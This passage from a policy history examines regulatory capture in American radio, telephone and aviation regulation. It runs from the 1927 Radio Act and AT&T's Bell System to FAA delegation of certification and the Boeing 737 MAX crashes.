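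The timing supports only part of the argument. The House had passed Wallace White's bill in March 1926, and the Senate passed Dill's before the summer recess, so *Oak Leaves* cannot have caused either. But it may explain why the two chambers, after failing to agree for years, did so that winter. The economist Charlotte Twight also challenged Hazlett's history, and Hazlett replied in *Oak Leaves and the Origins of the 1927 Radio Act* (1998) that her evidence confirmed it. Hoover may have failed to act because he wanted chaos, or because the government's lawyers had told him he had no authority.

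Moss and Fein (2003) make the main reply in *Radio Regulation Revisited*. They accept that Congress knew about property rights but dispute why it refused them. They find that lawmakers repeatedly raised the danger of a few owners controlling political speech. Representative Luther Johnson argued in 1926 that if a trust bought every newspaper, others could start new ones, but that the public would be helpless if a trust bought the limited number of stations. Moss and Fein add that the Act barred foreigners from holding licences, which reduced the number of possible buyers for existing stations. That clause would be odd in a law meant to enrich station owners. They also ask why politicians who merely wanted leverage did not regulate every industry this way.

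Hazlett's best answer is that the commission refused to widen the broadcast band, although more channels were the obvious remedy if the fear was too few voices. The commission said that listeners would have to buy new receivers, but they could have kept using the old band without them. Moss and Fein's evidence, however, concerns Congress rather than the commission. Both accounts can be largely right if lawmakers drafted the Act out of fear of monopoly and the commission then applied it in ways that suited the incumbents.

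Neither side settles whether property rights would have served listeners better. Jackson (2023), in *Dispelling Revisionist Myths Regarding Spectrum Property Rights in the 1920s*, concludes that, given how signals travelled and the limits of transmitters at the time, they would have brought more stations to cities but a substantial loss of service to rural areas. If he is right, the engineers' clear channels had a public benefit that a market would have destroyed, which makes capture harder to show under Carpenter and Moss's test. (Moss also helped write the reply to Hazlett.) Goodman doubts that Congress wanted a wide range of voices. Dill wrote that the government should let no one use the air "who does not promise to be good and well-behaved", and Goodman reads the debates as an effort to keep radical and indecent speech off it.

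The broadcasters asked for limits on entry and got them, so their intent is clear enough. Weak capture seems the most defensible reading of the commission's early decisions, since the regime ended the interference but gave incumbents more than ending it required.

### Manufacturers and networks after 1927

The commission sometimes ruled against incumbents, as when it refused to renew General Electric's licence for unlimited hours at its station WGY in Schenectady. The company appealed, and in *General Electric Co. v. Federal Radio Commission* (1929) the D.C. Circuit ruled in its favour, using a clause that let the court revise the commission's decisions. Congress removed that power in 1930 and limited the court to questions of law. Courts had ended Hoover's system in 1926, but after 1930 they mostly deferred to the system that replaced it. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Early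 Radio in the Federal Courts*, an expert noted in 1938 that the appeals court had set aside the regulator's findings only once in seven years.

RCA, General Electric and Westinghouse founded the National Broadcasting Company (NBC) in 1926, and the manufacturers increasingly exerted their influence through networks that supplied programmes to affiliated stations. By the end of 1938 three national networks had contracts with 341 of the country's 660 commercial stations, and network stations used 97 per cent of all night-time broadcasting power. Johnson's fear had largely come true under the law meant to prevent it. The contracts could be so strict that when the Mutual network bought the rights to the baseball World Series in 1939, stations tied to NBC and its rival CBS had to turn the games down.

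In 1941 the Federal Communications Commission, which had replaced the radio commission in 1934, limited affiliation contracts to two years, gave stations more freedom to reject network programmes and restricted the networks' ownership of stations. NBC and CBS sued and lost in the Supreme Court in 1943. NBC had to sell one of its two networks, which became the American Broadcasting Company. Counting the radio commission's years, the regulator was in its fifteenth year when it took this power from the largest firms in an established industry. One would not expect this from Bernstein's account of ageing agencies or Callander's account of growing lobbies.

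## Case history: the telephone

For most of the twentieth century, managers at the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) decided which devices Americans could attach to their telephone lines and who could carry their long-distance calls. AT&T, its local operating companies and its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, formed the Bell System. AT&T's managers secured this position by asking the government to regulate the company. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which curbed the radio networks in 1941, also regulated the telephone, but it left AT&T's rules largely alone until 1968.

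### Competition after the patents

Alexander Graham Bell's second basic patent expired on 30 January 1894. Roughly 6,000 independent telephone companies started up in the years that followed, most of them in towns Bell had never wired, according to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*. Bell refused to connect them to its lines or sell them equipment, so they bought equipment from other manufacturers. The larger independents moved into Bell's cities.

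The number of telephones, which had been growing by about 6 per cent a year, now grew by 20 per cent a year. By 1902 more than half of all towns with over 5,000 people had competing systems. Subscribers to one system could not call subscribers to the other, so many businesses paid for two telephones. Even so, *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) reports that two subscriptions typically cost less than one had under the monopoly. In competitive cities, Bell's average revenue per subscriber fell from $71.17 in 1894 to $31.32 in 1909, according to AT&T figures cited in *Innovation's Golden Triangle* (2016). By 1907 Bell had only about half of the country's telephones. That year a group of bankers led by the Morgan firm took over AT&T and made Theodore Vail its president.

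### Vail's bargain

Vail stopped trying to outbuild the independents and offered to buy those that competed directly with Bell. If the owners would not sell, he offered to leave their territory and connect them to Bell's long-distance lines, provided they promised not to expand. He also dropped the company's opposition to public control of its rates. In return he wanted freedom from competition, arguing in AT&T's 1910 annual report that competition was "inconsistent" with regulation. He argued that two exchanges in one town duplicated wires, conduits and switchboards for the same customers, while a single regulated company could put all the money into one network and earn a steady return that would attract more capital. AT&T advertised the idea as "One Policy, One System, Universal Service". "Universal" meant that any subscriber could reach any other, and had little to do with making telephones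 affordable.

This is close to what Stigler would expect, since the industry accepted limits on its prices in exchange for limits on newcomers. Bell also had reason to prefer state regulators to city governments. *The Competitive Years*, a study of 1894 to 1914, reports that 30 to 35 per cent of Bell's earnings came from New York and Chicago, so two hostile city governments could have done great damage. Owners of street railways and electric lighting companies, who already knew the local politicians, were also winning city franchises for competing exchanges. A state commission could set rates across a whole state and let city profits pay for rural lines. Vail set up an office to advise state legislators, and 31 states created commissions to regulate telephone companies between 1910 and 1920. Congress gave the Interstate Commerce Commission power over interstate telephone rates in 1910, but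 the commission considered only four telephone rate cases in the next 24 years.

Others made the argument before Vail. A Bell company in the Midwest distributed a pamphlet against telephone competition in 1898, and the economist Richard Ely wrote in 1900 that competing systems separate the people a telephone is meant to bring together. *The Competitive Years* also quotes a letter, which it credits to Vail and dates to 1906, reporting the advice of a former city official on the company's payroll. The official thought regulation was bound to come and that the company could get much easier terms by agreeing to it early. If the date is right, Bell's managers were weighing the bargain before Vail became president. Like Olney's advice to the railways, the letter shows what an industry hoped to get from its regulators but not how the regulators behaved.

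### The Kingsbury Commitment

In 1909 AT&T bought about 30 per cent of Western Union, the dominant telegraph company. AT&T's rivals complained to the Justice Department, which sued the company in Oregon in 1913 over its purchases of competitors in the Northwest. Albert Burleson, the new postmaster general, was also calling for the government to own the telephone system, as the British government had since 1911.

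On 19 December 1913 Nathan Kingsbury, an AT&T vice president, wrote to the attorney general promising that the company would sell its Western Union shares, stop buying competing telephone companies and let independents connect to its long-distance lines. In *Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds* (1913), written the same day, the president told his attorney general how pleased he was to see the company "volunteer". AT&T faced the prospect of both a lawsuit and nationalisation, so its offer looks much like the voluntary measures in the preemption model, where firms give up more as a law becomes more likely.

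AT&T sold the Western Union shares and connected the independents, but on terms that Broadband Breakfast describes as narrow. The offer covered only exchanges more than fifty miles apart, each call cost ten cents extra, and the whole call had to travel over Bell's wires. Independent companies gained a service for their customers but no help in building their own long-distance network.

The Oregon court imposed stricter terms in March 1914. In *United States of America v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company*, it found that Bell companies had combined to monopolise telephone traffic between Oregon, Washington and Idaho, and ordered them to sell their stake in a long-distance competitor. Bell's operators in Seattle had to connect each caller to whichever long-distance company the caller named, and the competitors could station an employee to listen to how the operators handled the calls.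 In September, after Spokane had granted Bell a new franchise, the court relaxed part of the decree and let Bell keep its interest in the competing exchange there, according to an order published by the U.S. Department of Justice.

The government also weakened the promise to stop buying competitors. In 1914 the attorney general announced that a town could still choose to have a single telephone company. In 1917 his department accepted a proposal from the independents themselves, who had found it expensive to fight Bell in its own cities. Bell could buy a competing company if it sold an equal number of telephones elsewhere. AT&T's figures, which History of Computer Communications' *Monopoly Asserted* reproduces, show how many telephones changed hands:

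| Years | Telephones Bell bought | Telephones Bell sold | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1912–1913 | 155,111 | 59,262 | 95,849 |
| 1914–1916 | 89,045 | 32,766 | 56,279 |
| 1917 | 131,853 | 10,333 | 121,520 |
| 1918–1919 | 161,436 | 181,982 | −20,546 |
| 1920 | 41,085 | 8,337 | 32,748 |
| 1921–1934 | 1,118,447 | 150,677 | 967,770 |

Janson and Yoo argue that the Kingsbury Commitment worked better than its critics admit, citing Bell's low purchases from 1914 to 1916. Bell bought far fewer telephones in those years than the 135,924 it had bought in 1912. But most of the fall came in 1913, before Kingsbury wrote his letter, so the threat of prosecution probably did as much as the promise to reduce purchases.

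### Burleson's year in charge

In July 1918 Congress let the president take control of the telephone and telegraph systems for the rest of the war, and Wilson put his postmaster general, Albert Burleson, in charge of them. The Post Office had no one who could run a telephone network. Burleson told every employee to carry on under the same officers, and in December he handed operations to a board made up entirely of industry executives. His contract with AT&T protected its dividend of $8 a share and covered its taxes and losses. He raised long-distance rates by 20 per cent and introduced a charge for installing a telephone, which AT&T had long wanted. The state now had full legal power over the rules, but the company's managers still applied them, and Burleson came to treat AT&T's president, Theodore Vail, as a confidential adviser.

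Janson and Yoo credit the telephone monopoly more to Burleson than to Vail, who is usually considered its architect. CircleID (2013), for example, credits Vail "above all others". Janson and Yoo point out that independents still had 45 per cent of the country's telephones in 1913, and that nothing about the technology made a monopoly inevitable. An operator at a manual switchboard could reach only about 10,000 lines, so a growing city needed more exchanges and costly trunk lines between them. In 1916 the cost per telephone was higher in larger companies. In August 1918, Burleson ordered competing companies to go ahead with their planned mergers. He appointed Kingsbury, whose letter had promised to stop purchases of competitors, to a two-member committee to negotiate the mergers. Burleson approved 34 mergers between competitors in all.

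Burleson's orders make his aims fairly clear, but they had little visible effect on Bell's size. Bell sold more telephones than it bought in both 1918 and 1919. Exchanges of territory could still end competition in individual towns by leaving a single company in each, but they did not increase Bell's share of the country's telephones. That share rose from about 55 per cent in 1913 to 64 per cent in 1921. Bell's net purchases from 1914 to 1920 came to about 190,000 telephones, little more than 1 per cent of the nearly 14 million in the country in 1921. Most of the increase must have come from Bell signing up new subscribers faster than the independents did.

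Burleson probably helped AT&T more by making public ownership unpopular. Telephone bills went up, operators across New England went on strike in April 1919, and the congressman who had sponsored the takeover apologised for it. The companies got their wires back on 31 July 1919, and nationalisation, one of the two threats behind Kingsbury's letter, never again came close to passing.

### Willis-Graham and the Communications Act

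In 1921 Congress removed most of the antitrust threat to Bell by passing the Willis-Graham Act, which exempted telephone mergers approved by the Interstate Commerce Commission. The independent companies had brought the bill to Congress, warning that some of them would go bankrupt if they could not sell or merge. From 1921 to 1934 the commission approved 271 of 274 acquisitions. Bell's net gain from purchases in those years was more than three times its gain from 1912 to 1920, so the law its competitors requested did more to enlarge Bell by purchase than Burleson's orders did.

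The approval rate is only weak evidence of regulatory capture, since many of the sellers wanted to sell and many customers were tired of paying for two telephones. AT&T's restraint was short-lived. After it bought 157,337 telephones in 1921, alarmed independents won a written assurance that it would buy more only where public convenience demanded it. Its purchases fell to 26,341 telephones in 1922 but rose to 124,611 in 1923.

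AT&T also got on well with the state commissions. In 1927 its president, Walter Gifford, assured their national association that "our policy and purpose are the same as yours" (*Speech by Walter S. Gifford*).

The Communications Act of 1934 moved federal oversight of the telephone to the new FCC and told it to pursue nationwide service "at reasonable charges". An early version of the bill would also have let the commission control the contracts between AT&T and Western Electric. Those contracts mattered because the local companies bought nearly all their equipment from Western Electric, and regulators set telephone rates high enough to cover the cost. AT&T objected, and Congress asked the FCC only to study the subject.

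The study grew into a long investigation under Commissioner Paul Walker. His 1938 draft recommended regulating Western Electric's prices and opening Bell's purchases to competitive bids. AT&T published a rebuttal and lobbied the other commissioners, and the FCC issued a milder report in 1939, according to History of Computer Communications. This is closer to capture than the merger approvals were, because AT&T's efforts and the change in policy are both on record. By 1939, Bell had 83 per cent of American telephones and 98 per cent of the long-distance wire.

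### The 1956 consent decree

The Justice Department used Walker's evidence in 1949 when it sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and make Bell buy its equipment competitively. AT&T argued that the network was reliable because one organisation designed, made and maintained every part of it. The Defense Department, which depended on Bell for missile systems and for running a nuclear weapons laboratory, urged the Justice Department not to break the company up.

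The argument about reliability largely succeeded, and the Justice Department settled in January 1956. AT&T kept Western Electric but agreed to stay out of almost every business except regulated communications, and to license its existing patents, in most cases without charge. The court supervising the decree kept the power to change it, which became important a generation later.

### The cup and the cradle

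Bell owned the telephones in its customers' homes and charged rent for them. Its tariff, the schedule of rates and conditions it filed with the FCC, barred customers from attaching any device the company had not supplied. Because the FCC had accepted the tariff, the company's rule had the force of law.

The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that clipped onto the mouthpiece so that other people in the room could not overhear a call. Its makers complained to the FCC in 1948 that Bell was threatening their customers. AT&T argued that the cup harmed the service by making the speaker's voice quieter and less distinct at the other end. The FCC agreed with AT&T in 1955.

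In *Hush-A-Phone Corporation v. United States* (1956), the D.C. Circuit overturned the decision. The judges did not dispute that the cup muffled speech, but they observed that a customer could get the same result by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, and that it affected only the two people talking. They held that a subscriber had a right to use the telephone in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". AT&T would now have to show that a device harmed other people.

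AT&T read the ruling narrowly and continued to ban most other attachments. Thomas Carter, a Texas businessman, sold a device called the Carterfone that let people with two-way radios, such as workers on remote oilfields, talk to people on the telephone. An operator at the base station placed an ordinary handset in its cradle, and the device passed the sound between telephone and radio without an electrical connection to the line. Carter sold about 3,500 of them. When Bell threatened to cut off his customers, he filed an antitrust suit, and the court asked the FCC to rule on the tariff first.

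This time AT&T went beyond complaining about sound quality. It argued that it could not be responsible for the whole system unless it controlled every part, since nobody would know whose equipment had caused a fault. In June 1968 the FCC found that the Carterfone did not materially harm the network, and that AT&T could protect itself by banning devices that did. It struck down the general ban and ruled that the ban had been unlawful from the start.

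AT&T then allowed outside equipment if customers rented a protective unit from the company to place between the equipment and the line. The unit was meant to stop a faulty device from putting a dangerous voltage on a wire that a repairman was handling, and to stop strong signals from leaking into neighbouring conversations. A National Academy of Sciences panel agreed in 1970 that these dangers were real, but concluded that technical standards and certification could prevent them as well as AT&T's units could. Independent telephone companies had also long used other makers' equipment on the same national network without such units. In 1975 the FCC began to replace the units with a registration programme that let any manufacturer sell a device that met published limits. State regulators sued to stop the change because equipment rentals helped keep local rates low, but they lost.

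### MCI and the break-up

Long-distance competition began with a 1963 request to the FCC from a small firm called Microwave Communications, Inc. (MCI), which wanted to run a private radio link between Chicago and St Louis for businesses with offices in both cities. Microwave relays sent calls between towers, so a newcomer no longer had to string wire across the country. AT&T and other carriers objected that the link would waste scarce frequencies, that MCI's equipment was unreliable, and that newcomers would take the most profitable routes and leave everyone else to pay for the rest. In 1969 the FCC approved the application by four votes to three. The majority thought customers could decide whether to accept a plainer service at a lower price.

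The FCC meant to open only private lines to competition. In 1974 MCI began to sell Execunet, which let a customer dial a local number, enter a code and reach any telephone in the cities MCI served. This was ordinary long-distance service, and in 1975 the FCC ordered MCI to stop. The D.C. Circuit reversed the order in 1977 because the FCC had never determined that the public interest required AT&T to have a monopoly of long-distance calls. The FCC then ruled that AT&T did not have to provide the connections MCI wanted, and the court overturned that ruling too.

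The Justice Department had filed another antitrust suit in November 1974. It accused AT&T of using its local exchanges to obstruct long-distance competitors, and its purchasing to shut out other equipment makers. AT&T answered that the network worked as a single machine and needed one organisation to plan and run it, and that the FCC already supervised the conduct in question. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, urged the Justice Department to drop the case on grounds of national security. In September 1981, after the government had presented its evidence, Judge Harold Greene refused to dismiss the suit, writing that the evidence so far showed several kinds of violations over a long period.

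AT&T settled in January 1982 before Greene could reach a verdict, so no court made a final ruling on the argument that the network needed a single manager. The settlement, which replaced the 1956 decree, tested that argument in practice. On 1 January 1984 AT&T gave up its 22 local operating companies, which became seven regional groups, and kept its long-distance lines and Western Electric. The local companies had to offer every long-distance carrier connections equal to AT&T's. Callers across the country could soon choose their carrier, as the Oregon court had ordered for callers in Seattle seventy years earlier.

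### Why the regulator moved last

AT&T's control lasted partly because its interests matched those of the officials who supervised it. State commissions wanted cheap local service, and a monopoly could subsidize it with revenue from long-distance calls and business equipment. The FCC had a duty to promote nationwide service and relied on AT&T for most of what it knew about costs and engineering. Any rule that let in a competitor might raise the price of home telephone service, and AT&T could always argue that it would.

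The independents had once accepted a share of the monopoly too, in the form of territories without competition. Carter and MCI had no territory to protect, and could make money only if the rules changed. Stigler saw an advantage in having a great deal at stake, and from the 1960s AT&T's opponents had that advantage too. They could also go to court, where a judge had to decide a particular complaint and could ask what harm AT&T had proved. AT&T responded by turning to Congress, where in 1976 well over a hundred members sponsored a bill to restore much of the company's protection. Opponents called it the Bell bill, and it did not pass.

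The FCC deserves some credit for ruling in Carter's favor and licensing MCI. But it tried to stop competition in ordinary long-distance calls, and it failed to control Western Electric's prices in the decades after Walker's draft. At Greene's trial, two former heads of the FCC bureau responsible for AT&T testified that the commission had never been able to regulate the company effectively.

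## Case history: aviation

AT&T kept its position for most of a century because it owned the network. The Wright brothers had only a patent, which gave them much less control. The patent, granted in 1906, covered their method of balancing an aeroplane by changing the angle of the wings' outer edges. The Wrights twisted the wings, while Glenn Curtiss, a rival manufacturer, used hinged flaps. They sued him in 1909. In 1913 a federal judge found for the Wrights and called them "pioneer inventors in the aeroplane art", and an appeals court agreed in January 1914, according to ABA Journal's *Wright Brothers Awarded Patent on Flying Machine*. Pioneer status meant courts would read the patent broadly enough to cover Curtiss's flaps.

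Orville Wright could now have blocked nearly every aircraft maker in the country (Wilbur had died in 1912), but he hardly tried. The Wright Company sued Curtiss again but nobody else, and Curtiss went on selling aeroplanes. Orville bought out most of his fellow shareholders, and in October 1915 sold the company and its patents to a group of New York investors. In December 1916 their new firm, Wright-Martin, asked every major manufacturer for 5 per cent of the cost of each aeroplane, with a minimum of $10,000 a year. Because of the minimum, a company that built less than $200,000 worth of aircraft a year would have paid more than 5 per cent.

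### The patent pool of 1917

The army and navy bought most American aircraft and expected manufacturers to pass the fee on to them. *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy* describes their response. Franklin Roosevelt, then assistant secretary of the navy, took the problem to the government's aeronautical research committee. Charles Walcott, who ran its executive committee, advised President Wilson to acquire the troublesome patents "by purchase or condemnation", and Congress added that power to a naval spending bill. The committee then offered manufacturers a patent pool with a royalty of 1.25 per cent. Wright-Martin and Curtiss joined in June 1917 and immediately received contracts worth millions of dollars. Curtiss's lawyer wrote the agreement, under which members dropped their patent claims against each other. The pool soon held nearly 200 patents, according to *Fighting Against the 'Air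 Trust' Stigma*.

For decades historians wrote that the patent fight had paralysed the industry and left the government no choice. Katznelson and Howells (2015) argue in *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up* that officials invented the crisis. Curtiss had $11 million in orders by October 1916, compared with sales of $6 million in all of 1915, and European manufacturers typically paid more than 5 per cent to use aeronautical patents. *Yes, The Aviation Industry Was Nearly Derailed by the Wright Brothers' Patent* (2015), a reply on Patent Progress, a blog that favours patent reform, disputes one of their main contentions. The orders show that the patent had not stopped production, but not what the new fee would have done in wartime. Either way, the government took the power to block from investors who had held it for 20 months, and Curtiss, the Wrights' old opponent, gained most.

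Orville Wright declined the first federal pilot's licence in April 1927, when he had owned no part of the business for more than eleven years. William MacCracken, a lawyer and the new regulator, next offered it to Charles Lindbergh, an air mail pilot who had not yet crossed the Atlantic. Lindbergh thought MacCracken deserved it more, so MacCracken received the first licence himself.

### Why the industry wanted a regulator

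In the early 1920s airlines faced a sceptical public and had poor aircraft, no liability insurance and no network of airports or lit routes. Downs's *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926* describes manufacturers who distrusted each other and fought over a tiny market. Federal licences could reassure passengers and insurers where a company's own promises could not, and the government could pay for beacons that no single airline could afford. Hoover called aviation "the only industry that favors it be regulated by the government". Lee considers this an exaggeration that Hoover supplied for a congressman's speech. Broadcasters were soon asking Hoover for regulation too.

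The railways also unintentionally helped to create the airlines. They complained that the Post Office's own mail planes were taking their revenue. In 1925 Clyde Kelly, a congressman friendly to the railways, got a law passed that let the Post Office hire private carriers to fly the mail instead. The contracts attracted large investors, who then wanted stable rules.

For years Congress had failed to pass an aviation law. A quarrel over military aircraft ended the delay. In September 1925 the navy airship Shenandoah crashed in a storm. General Billy Mitchell accused the government of criminal neglect and campaigned for one department to run all aviation, civil and military. A House committee seemed ready to recommend this. To get ahead of the committee, President Coolidge asked his college friend Dwight Morrow, a banker at J. P. Morgan, to lead an inquiry. The Morrow Board heard 99 witnesses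 and reported in just over a month, two weeks before the House committee.

The board advised Congress to keep civil and military aviation apart. Eno Center for Transportation's *Calvin Coolidge (1923-1929)* lists its main civil recommendations: federal inspection of aircraft, federal licences for pilots, federally built navigation aids and a new bureau in the Commerce Department. The industry had wanted much of this for years, but the president put it at the top of the agenda to defeat a plan he disliked.

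The industry had more influence over the drafting. MacCracken wrote much of the House bill while he was general counsel of National Air Transport, a mail carrier he had helped found. His version covered flights within a single state, which alarmed defenders of states' rights. As a compromise, Congress required federal licences only for interstate and foreign commerce but made everyone on the federal airways follow federal traffic rules.

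The Air Commerce Act of May 1926 told the commerce secretary to register aircraft, rate their airworthiness, examine pilots, write traffic rules, run the airways and publish the causes of accidents. It left airports to the cities and did not cover fares. Section 3 let the secretary accept reports from "properly qualified persons employed by the manufacturers or owners of aircraft", so the industry's employees could help apply the law from the start. MacCracken took charge of the new office that August, and the FAA's *The First Federal Aviation Regulator* notes that his first regulations came out of many conferences with pilots, operators, manufacturers and the armed services.

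### Scandal and crashes

The Post Office had more influence than MacCracken's office over which airlines survived, because mail contracts paid most of their bills. In 1930 Congress gave the postmaster general, Walter Brown, wide control over those contracts. Brown held meetings with the large airlines to divide the routes and asked MacCracken, by then a private lawyer representing airlines, to chair them. Three companies got most of the contracts. Smaller operators complained, and Senator Hugo Black opened an investigation. MacCracken refused to testify, the Senate had him arrested for contempt, and the Supreme Court upheld the Senate's power to do so.

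In February 1934 the Roosevelt administration cancelled every air mail contract. Army pilots flew the mail instead, and about a dozen of them died in crashes. Private carriers returned in June under a new law that forced companies owning both airlines and aircraft factories to split up, which separated Boeing from United Airlines. As in 1917, the government's power came from being the main customer.

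On 6 May 1935 a TWA airliner crashed in Missouri and killed Bronson Cutting, a senator from New Mexico. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Air Commerce ran the radio beacons that guided such flights, and it also investigated the accident. It blamed the airline, among others, while TWA blamed the government's equipment. A Senate committee severely criticised the bureau. Downs believes Congress later created an independent investigator because the bureau had a conflict of interest when it judged accidents it may have helped to cause.

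The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 moved aviation to a new independent authority, with a separate board to investigate accidents. It also gave the government control over fares and routes. The airlines' trade association had lobbied for these controls because airlines had been underbidding each other for mail contracts. Carriers already in business received permanent rights to their routes. Cutting's death explains much of the urgency about safety, but Stigler's theory better explains the economic half of the law. The law led to the licensing board that Stigler used as an example, which refused every new trunk airline.

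On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Both were flying outside the controlled airways, where pilots had to see and avoid each other. Two collisions between airliners and military jets followed in the spring of 1958, and in August Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency, later renamed the Federal Aviation Administration, with authority over civil and military traffic. The agency took its powers mainly from other parts of the state, namely the armed forces and the civil aviation bodies that had succeeded the Civil Aeronautics Authority of 1938. Manufacturers lost little, and section 314 of the Act that created the agency confirmed that its head could delegate certification work to private persons.

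### Employees who sign for the government

The FAA issues a type certificate for a new design and an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft built to that design. To get a type certificate, a manufacturer submits certification plans, which set out the rules each system must meet and the tests or calculations that will show it complies. The FAA decides which plans its own staff will check and which it will delegate. In delegated certification, a designee, usually an employee of the manufacturer, reviews the evidence and signs a finding of compliance on the FAA's behalf. The FAA can withdraw a delegation at any time and for any reason.

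FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005), the rule behind today's system, traces how delegation spread:

| Introduced | Who could do what |
|---|---|
| 1920s | Private individuals, including doctors who examined pilots, carried out inspections and tests |
| 1940s | Individual engineers and inspectors checked designs and production |
| 1950s | Makers of small aeroplanes, engines and propellers approved their own products |
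| 1960s | Repair stations, airlines and manufacturers approved alterations to existing designs |
| 1978 | Repair stations and airlines used their own data for major repairs |
| 2005 | Any qualified organisation could take on any task that the law allowed the FAA to delegate |

The FAA cited its workload as the reason, which had grown fivefold in about 50 years. In *Watching the Watchmaker*, Downer (2009) argues that hiring more staff would not have solved the problem. One of his examples is the test in which engineers fire dead birds from a cannon into a running engine. The rules set the speed at 200 knots, roughly an aircraft's speed at takeoff or landing. The pilots' union objected that aircraft may fly at 250 knots at low altitude. The FAA replied that a faster bird can do less damage, because of how the spinning blade slices it. Whether it does depends on how the particular blade bends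 and cracks, which the engineers who designed it know best. A certification programme involves many such judgements.

The FAA's staff have sometimes lacked the knowledge to do certification work themselves. A 1989 internal review found that they had delegated practically all the work on the Boeing 747-400's flight management computer because they did not understand it well enough to contribute. Between 1980 and 1992 the number of designees, who do certification work on the FAA's behalf, rose by 330 per cent in the two main branches, while the FAA's certification staff grew by 31 per cent. The ratio went from about three designees per FAA employee to eleven. By 1993 designees carried out between 90 and 95 per cent of regulatory activity, according to congressional auditors.

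Downer concludes that because FAA staff cannot fully judge an aircraft, they judge whether the people building it are competent, honest and willing to admit doubts. They do this by talking to engineers and hearing what colleagues think of each other's work. He calls this "second-order" regulation and finds it among British defence and oil regulators too. Defenders of this system say that manufacturers have their own reasons to build safe aircraft, and the DC-10's history supports this. After several well-publicised accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, airlines cancelled options to buy it, and its maker eventually had to merge with Boeing. Downer agrees but notes that a company whose future depends on a new model is also under pressure to finish it quickly and cheaply.

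If he is right, delegation can work only while engineers speak freely to the regulator. The 2005 rule put more of the company between the engineers and the FAA. Under the older system for large aircraft, the FAA appointed individual engineers and supervised them. The new rule let it authorise a company to run its own certification unit, and the FAA would supervise the unit's procedures. An industry committee had developed recommendations for the rule, and one of its members, General Electric's engine business, was pleased that the FAA had kept the spirit of those recommendations. Unions representing FAA inspectors and air traffic controllers opposed the rule. Boeing objected that the FAA still planned to review each unit's individual members. The FAA kept the review but expected experienced companies to choose their own members eventually.

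Delegation was highest for the newest and most complex systems, which fits Downer's explanation better than Bernstein's theory of ageing agencies, although the growth of delegation over 80 years seems to support Bernstein's theory.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft the FAA had first certified in 1967. Boeing gave it larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that pushed the nose down automatically. The FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017. A Lion Air flight crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In each case one faulty sensor had signalled that the nose was too high, and MCAS pushed it down repeatedly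 while the pilots struggled to raise it.

The FAA initially delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing. By late 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87 per cent. The auditors' 1993 estimate for the agency's work in general was at least as high, although they were counting different things, so the share alone can't explain the crashes.

The failures to share information were more serious. During testing, Boeing made MCAS much stronger and extended it to low speeds. According to an official timeline reported by Courthouse News, FAA staff on the flight tests knew of changes to the system, but the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft did not. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and assumed that crews would correct a malfunction within seconds, although one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result catastrophic.

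In *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The structure of Boeing's certification unit did not give its members enough independence, and the FAA's guidance dealt poorly with new technology in old designs. Two of the office's 14 recommendations are still listed as open, including one to update the rule on changed versions of existing aircraft.

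The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, calls this regulatory capture. But the report also describes Boeing concealing information from the FAA, which complicates the charge, because a company has less need to hide things from a regulator it controls. Carpenter and Moss's test would require evidence that Boeing deliberately shifted FAA policy, in addition to withholding facts. The case against second-order regulation is stronger than the case for capture. The FAA relied on the judgement of Boeing's engineers, and important doubts within the company did not reach the officials who needed to know about them.

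Defenders of delegation point to the accident record. The Senate Commerce Committee cites FAA figures showing that US airline deaths per 100 million passengers fell by 95 per cent in the 20 years before 2018. Worldwide, about 50 people died among 4.1 billion airline passengers in 2017. Downer cites an earlier study of 120 major accidents from 1982 to 1991 with known causes, which attributed 15 to the aircraft and 86 to human error.

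This is good evidence that heavy delegation is compatible with very safe flying, but it doesn't show that delegation made flying safe, since training, radar and engines improved over the same years. The division between human and mechanical causes is also less clear than it looks, because an aircraft can create problems its pilots were never told about. Downer (2016) gives a better explanation of the record in *The Aviation Paradox*. Airliners are reliable because manufacturers change proven designs slowly and learn from millions of hours in service. An industry-wide average is therefore a poor guide to the safety of a new feature, and MCAS had almost no service history when it failed. Fewer than 400 MAX aircraft were flying when regulators grounded them.

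### After the crashes

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act kept delegation but changed who chooses the designees. The FAA must now approve each new member of a company's certification unit, the kind of review that Boeing had opposed in 2005. The FAA must also assign its own specialists to advise the members who make findings of compliance, and a manager who interferes with those members' work can face a civil penalty. The FAA may not delegate a finding on a critical airliner system until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about any new system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command.

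These measures fit Downer's account, since most of them give the regulator a better view of the people and their assumptions. They had not solved the problem of independence by February 2024, when an expert panel required by the Act reported on Boeing. The panel found that a reorganisation had made it harder to retaliate against designees, but that managers could still influence designees' pay and layoff rankings.

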